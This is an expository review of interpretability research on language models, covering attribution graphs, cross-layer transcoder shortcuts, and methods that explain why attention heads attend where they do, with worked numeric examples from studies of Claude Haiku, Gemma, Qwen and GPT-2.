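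w(s → t) = V(s, t) + contributions through attention

V(s, t) is the dot product of the direction that t reads with the sum of what s writes in the layers before t. It is the same for every prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues call such weights global. The source's activation, the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the error nodes are local to the prompt.

An edge from a feature at "Dallas" to a feature at the final "is" has to go through attention, so V contributes nothing to it. Even a complete table of global weights would omit how the model moves information about the city to the position where it predicts the answer.

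The global weights are also hard to read because millions of features share a few thousand dimensions. Suppose ten million features had random directions of length 1 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The typical weight between two features would be about 0.016, but by chance each feature would have weights of at least 0.0625 in magnitude with about 600 others. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. These chance weights have no effect between features that are never active together, but they can hide the connections that matter. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to apparently unrelated features.

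To filter out interference, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

TWERA(s, t) = V(s, t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over a large set of texts. A weight of 0.5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.3 if the source has activation 6 whenever the target is active. After this reweighting, many more of the top connections made sense, but the ranking now depended heavily on the activation statistics. The formula also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

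Global weights were easier to interpret when the researchers considered only features used in addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 problems of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. Features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, fed into features for answers ending in 5. Most connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. This is good evidence of a circuit that holds across inputs, although the problems share one format and the weights omit the attention that brings the two numbers together.

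Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used global weights to label features without collecting examples of text that activates them. Their method, WeightLens, finds tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with a feature's input direction. It adds tokens from the labels of strongly connected earlier features, then runs the model to check that each token activates the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the labels were at least as good as those from existing methods.

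WeightLens can't label features that depend on context, because no token activates them reliably. For these features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues trace which earlier features and attention heads activated the feature on each text, then group texts with similar causes. A feature can have several such groups, so two graphs can contain the same feature even if the model activated it in different ways.

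### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are among the successes, and even these graphs capture only a small part of the model's computation. Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the original findings, according to an overview on Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features and graphs.

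Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. If features and tokens supply 90% of the input at each of four steps, completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

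*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts. Its CLT uses a fixed total of 360 active features per token, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. With ten active features in every layer instead, the replacement score was 0.577. The better version still left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

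On unusual text, error nodes can dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitalization and spelling, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Holding attention fixed can hide the most important step even when there are few error nodes. In one multiple-choice question, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the answer to a feature active on tokens after "(B)", but didn't show how the model had selected 1945 over the other years. Using separate interventions, the researchers found three features that mark correct answers and affect the choice, but they could only guess how these features direct attention. Kamath and colleagues later added attributions for attention scores.

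Graphs also omit inactive features, which matter when the model answers because a feature was suppressed. In Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. To find such cases, the researchers had to compare prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

Neither score shows whether the CLT uses the model's own mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph's predictions are therefore more reliable for the next few layers than for effects many layers later.

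### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

The CLT's ability to write to many layers may encourage it to skip steps that the model performs. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate this in a small network whose algorithm they wrote themselves. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

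e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1.

The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognized combinations of inputs and wrote i directly, like a lookup table. The CLT replaced a two-step circuit with two one-step circuits. The two descriptions give the same outputs but predict different results from an intervention. Setting e to zero in the example makes the network's i fall to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the CLT, i stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on e.

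The usual sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Reusing an early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating new features in later layers, whether or not the model computes something new there.

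Evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout. Zhuo and colleagues found a milder pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. The number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where the MLP outputs were among the hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 had 13.8, more than expected from how hard its outputs were to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues agree that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. These counts don't prove that the features skip real steps, since some may represent a concept that the model only strengthens from layer to layer.

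The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the CLT's graph, the answer comes mostly from features for individual tokens in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorization. The graph from transcoders trained for each layer also includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model therefore seems to have a general mechanism that the CLT's graph leaves out, but nobody knows the true circuit, so the example can't show which graph is closer to it.

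A CLT's better scores don't establish that its graphs are more faithful to the model either. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, while completeness was nearly the same. CLT graphs have shorter paths, which are less likely to pass through an error node. Skipping a real step would therefore tend to raise the replacement score.

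Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a CLT could hide real interactions between layers, but thought its simpler graphs were worth the risk. Single-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how a model works. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes a toy model of absolute values in which a transcoder uses a different mechanism from the model's.

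### Comparing graphs across prompts

Graphs for related prompts may contain different features even when the model seems to do the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew, so a larger CLT can describe each prompt better but make graphs harder to compare.

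Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, measured how often features recur across 100 prompts per concept in Gemma-2-2B. Their graphs explain the score of a linear probe for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness instead of the next token. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers conclude that the varied graphs share a stable core.

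The ratio exaggerates the agreement. A feature found in 12% of graphs is six times as common as one found in 2%, but it is still missing from 88% of them. The researchers also chose the features for their predictive power, which favours features that are often active. Some of the features may reflect the dataset more than the concept. One appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall-only prompts, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are common in the reasoning questions.

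*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026) tests whether groups of features play the same role on different prompts. Birardi and Paulo's program checks how each feature in a graph responds to a few short test sentences and groups features by the words they respond to. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the first state's groups and amplified the matching groups from the second state's graph. They didn't freeze attention. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer.

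| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The program's labels also worked about as well as human ones. With Dallas as the target, the program's groups redirected 40 of the other 49 states' prompts to Austin, and groups labelled by people redirected 38.

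These results greatly extend the Dallas example, but each question uses a single sentence pattern, so they don't show whether the groups would work if the question were worded differently. They are also weaker evidence for the intermediate step. For each pair, the researchers tried every combination of the groups for the input, the intermediate fact and the answer, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. A pair could therefore count as a success because amplifying features for "Austin" produced that answer without reasoning through Texas.

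In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a planning role that different features fill in different prompts. They studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after which the model has to choose "an" before it can output "accountant". They built an attribution graph for every example in five Qwen-3 models and used a rule to find the planning features, which are active at the last word and either promote the planned noun or respond to texts containing it. These might be features for "accountant" in one prompt and for "architect" in another.

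Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on examples the model got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on examples the model got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. The effects almost disappeared when the correct article was "a", which is much more common. The planning features therefore seem to matter mainly when the model has to produce "an" instead of its usual "a".

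The same approach worked for choosing between "is" and "are" but less well for Spanish articles. On a longer task, writing rhyming couplets, the results differed from those for Claude. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude Haiku activates features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before starting the line that ends with that word, although they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. When Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen models on 985 opening lines of couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned the rest of the line around it.

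## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name directly to the answer. The graph holds attention fixed, so it shows that the model copied "Sally" but not why the heads attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to cover this step. They split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features and work out which heads carry each edge.

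### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, which lets them write both vectors in a head's attention score, x_dᵀ W_QK x_s, as sums:

x_d = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ + b + e_d and x_s = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ + b + e_s

Each a is a feature's activation and each f its direction. The bias b is a constant, and e is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Multiplying the two sums gives

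score(d, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ) + terms with b + terms with e

The terms add up to the whole score. Kamath and colleagues call this split a QK attribution and rank the terms by size.

Suppose the text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue", so some heads should attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". In this invented example, two features are active at each token, with their activations in brackets. Each cell is the product of the two features' activations and the pair's coefficient, fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ.

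| At "Mary" (destination) | "Token after Mary" (3) at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (2) at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

The four pairs contribute 5.0. If the bias and error terms add 0.4, the score is 5.4, and most of it comes from two pairs.

Kamath and colleagues found this pattern on the real prompt. "Mary" features interacted with "token after Mary" features, the aunt-or-uncle features interacted with each other, and interactions between the two groups were weak. The heads make at least two separate comparisons, because a single comparison would make the rows of the table proportional. The bias at the destination also interacted with name features at the source, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in general. *Interactions Between Crosscoder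 Features* (2026) splits scores in a similar way to isolate the tokens a head tends to attend to regardless of the destination.

ACC++ also splits scores into pairs, but it uses channels taken from the weights and interprets them afterwards. QK attributions start with features that already have descriptions, so they depend on the SAE's quality. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for matching features without a trained dictionary.

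### Crediting each edge to heads

A QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens. To use it on a graph, researchers need to know which heads carry an edge, which is hard to compute in a transcoder graph. At each layer of GPT-2 Small, information can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, giving 13 options. There are 28,561 (13⁴) paths between features four layers apart, and about 4.8 million between features six layers apart. Paths that stop at intermediate tokens add more.

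Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to limit every edge to a single attention step:

- replace each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, whose features move between tokens along a learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns
- train SAEs on the output of each attention layer and add their features to the graph as nodes
- train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connect only features in adjacent layers

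They chose residual stream SAEs because, with the other two methods, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. However, edges now run through the real MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, so the strength of an edge through an MLP may hold only near the current prompt.

An edge between adjacent layers has three parts, which pass through the attention heads, through the MLP block, and directly along the residual stream. The contribution of head h to the attention part is its head loading:

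loading(h) = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × A(t, s)

Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, a_s and a_t are their activations, and A(t, s) is the head's attention weight. Suppose a_s is 3 and a_t is 1. A head with a coupling of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 1.2, while a second head with a coupling of 1 and an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.15. The researchers would examine the first head's QK attributions because it accounts for most of the edge.

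Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, make this step easier by changing the model. They trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on every connection between tokens, while keeping its loss close to the original (a target of 3.50, compared with 3.48). Only 0.22% of the attention connections remained active. They then needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of an edge in an attribution graph. However, the retrained model may do a task differently from the original, so its simpler circuits don't necessarily describe GPT-2.

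### Induction, antonyms and multiple choice

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their attention scores rose for names, especially names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the input to the QK halves of these heads. This left the information available for copying unchanged, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

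The induction circuit also needed another set of heads to supply the first "Sally" with the information that it follows "Aunt". The attention scores of these heads came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" interacting with features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the preceding word. Both steps of the circuit therefore used categories broader than exact tokens.

The second case was the French prompt for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), which Haiku completes with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, but it didn't show what turned one into the other. A limited set of heads carried these edges. These heads attended partly because of "opposite" features at the destination and "adjective" features at the source. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict "petit" and synonyms such as "faible".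 Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

Draye and colleagues studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in their sparse GPT-2 and say their results agree with those from Haiku. Five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. "Opposite" features guided attention in both GPT-2 and Haiku, but the rule differed, because they acted at the source in GPT-2 and at the destination in Haiku.

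The third case was the question about the end of the Second World War, where the original graph didn't show why Haiku chose option B, 1945. The heads that carried the answer responded to "correct answer" features at the source. The bias at the destination also contributed, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, and the effects on the model's answer supported this account. How the model recognizes 1945 as correct is still largely unknown, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

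### Heads that check whether two things match

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question.

The answer came from a feature for plausible properties of things on the yellow prompt and from a feature for discordant statements on the red prompt. Both of these features received strong input from "banana", where the active features, including general noun features and some for bananas, were similar on the two prompts. The small differences between the two sets didn't explain the opposite results.

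Different heads carried the edge on the two prompts, "concordance heads" on the yellow one and "discordance heads" on the red one. The combination of yellow at the destination and banana at the source raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while red and banana did the reverse. In a simplified version with one number at each position, the banana's colour is 1 at the source, and the colour in the question is 1 for yellow and −1 for red. A concordance head might multiply the product of these numbers by 2, giving a score of 2 for yellow and −2 for red, while a discordance head would multiply it by −2 and give the opposite scores. The heads' weights are consistent with this explanation, since the eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads.

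On the yellow prompt, the researchers then added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one, but only in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. One possible reason is that an answer has to pass several checks to count as correct but needs to fail only one to count as wrong.

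The same heads were active when the model judged whether 18 + 5 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with "5" at the second number, which raised the concordance heads' scores. With 18 + 6 = 23, the feature interacted with "6" and raised the discordance heads' scores instead. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. The evidence is weaker than in the banana example because it consists of attention patterns and attributions, without an intervention.

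### A rule in place of a list of edges

Listing the edges for the yellow banana, the red banana and the sum would give three different circuits, with different features and different heads carrying the important edge. A rule such as "a concordance head attends to an earlier token when its properties match those at the current one" covers all three. We can also use it to predict which heads will be active on a new statement before building a graph for it.

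Such a rule can hold across prompts because the coefficient fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ, like the global weights in an attribution graph, is the same for every prompt. Only the features' activations change. Researchers can calculate the coefficient for every pair of features in advance, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that these coefficients are quite sparse. However, Kamath and colleagues found their rules by studying individual prompts, so the rules still need testing on other prompts.

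In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and used the weights to write rules for when each feature should be active. One feature in the first layer has the rule "if the text contains 'If' and later 'then'". About 100 rules of this form described most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers.

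These results show that fixed rules can predict some of what attention does on new text. But the test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish a feature's strongest examples from text where it was inactive. A list of 100 rules for one output feature is also much less compact than the rule for the concordance heads.

### What the scores leave out

A head's attention to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the others, but a QK attribution explains each score separately. Friedman and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature that is active on "com" when it follows "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The word "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. For example, if "://" has a score of 3 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the attention weight on "://" is 0.67. Adding "twitter" with a score of 5 lowers that weight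 to 0.11, although the attribution for "://" hasn't changed.

This kind of competition affected many features, even in the first layer. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate attributions for the competing tokens, but they have to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

Position causes another difficulty. Many models use rotary embeddings, which make the QK coefficient for a pair of features depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of induction, although it should matter when a text mentions several people with titles and each name has to be matched with the title just before it.

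The case studies also cover only a few prompts in one model. Kamath and colleagues named the heads after their roles on those prompts and expect them to have other roles elsewhere. Attention attribution is not yet standard in the available tools. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training transcoders and building graphs, still holds attention fixed and lists attention attribution as an important next step.

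### Trained replacements for attention layers

If a head has several roles, or several heads share one, the individual head may be the wrong unit to describe. Using multi-token transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues found signs that heads share roles. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. But these transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

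In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a replacement for attention layers that forms its own attention patterns. In each layer of Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at each token. Each small head can write in only one direction, so its output is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number. About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to computation spread across several of the original heads.

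In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found small heads that respond to specific properties of numbers. On "36+62=", three of them carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and the third to final digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The same heads would combine differently for another sum, so each head's rule applies to many problems.

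In other cases, smaller heads make a general rule harder to see. One small head in Pythia repeats only the word "you", and another repeats only surnames. Each is easier to describe than a full induction head but is active on fewer prompts, so a circuit for copying would again depend on which words are being copied. In Pythia, the small heads also share QK weights in groups of 64. The researchers failed to find any small heads that work together as the two steps of induction do.

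Researchers can now combine these heads with transcoders in one graph. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a version for Qwen3-1.7B that lists the pairs of features behind each small head's attention.

### Heads with several roles

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines what a head does on ordinary text instead of on prompts written for one task. Anthropic's HeadVis tool shows a head's attention patterns, outputs and QK attributions across many texts. By June 2026, it covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

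One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to attend from one line break to the previous one, which helps measure the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". These roles formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. If the head appears in the circuits for three prompts, it could therefore be doing an unrelated computation in each.

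Even the head's role for years was hard to state exactly. Attributions on individual examples suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The attributions had identified the right features without giving a rule that worked on every input.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions seems to be the opposite case. It is also active when the model labels a text's sentiment or continues a dialogue, with different features active in each task. Yet in all of them, the head matches content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce that content, then copies it. The "correct answer" feature and other features for relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them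 close together. Comparing lists of active features would suggest separate mechanisms, but the head may apply one rule in every task. Luger and colleagues think this is the best explanation but aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a few examples and the rule is too vague to test.

They could test a more precise rule for another head, which attends from a country to a city that doesn't belong to it. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. It does this because of its QK weights. A country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the similarity between the head's query for the country and its keys for those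 cities is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries.

On ordinary text, the rule fits less well. Some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places, and others connect places in the same region. In one example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian organization and written features for Zambia at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, still far below the original value. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of what this head does with places.
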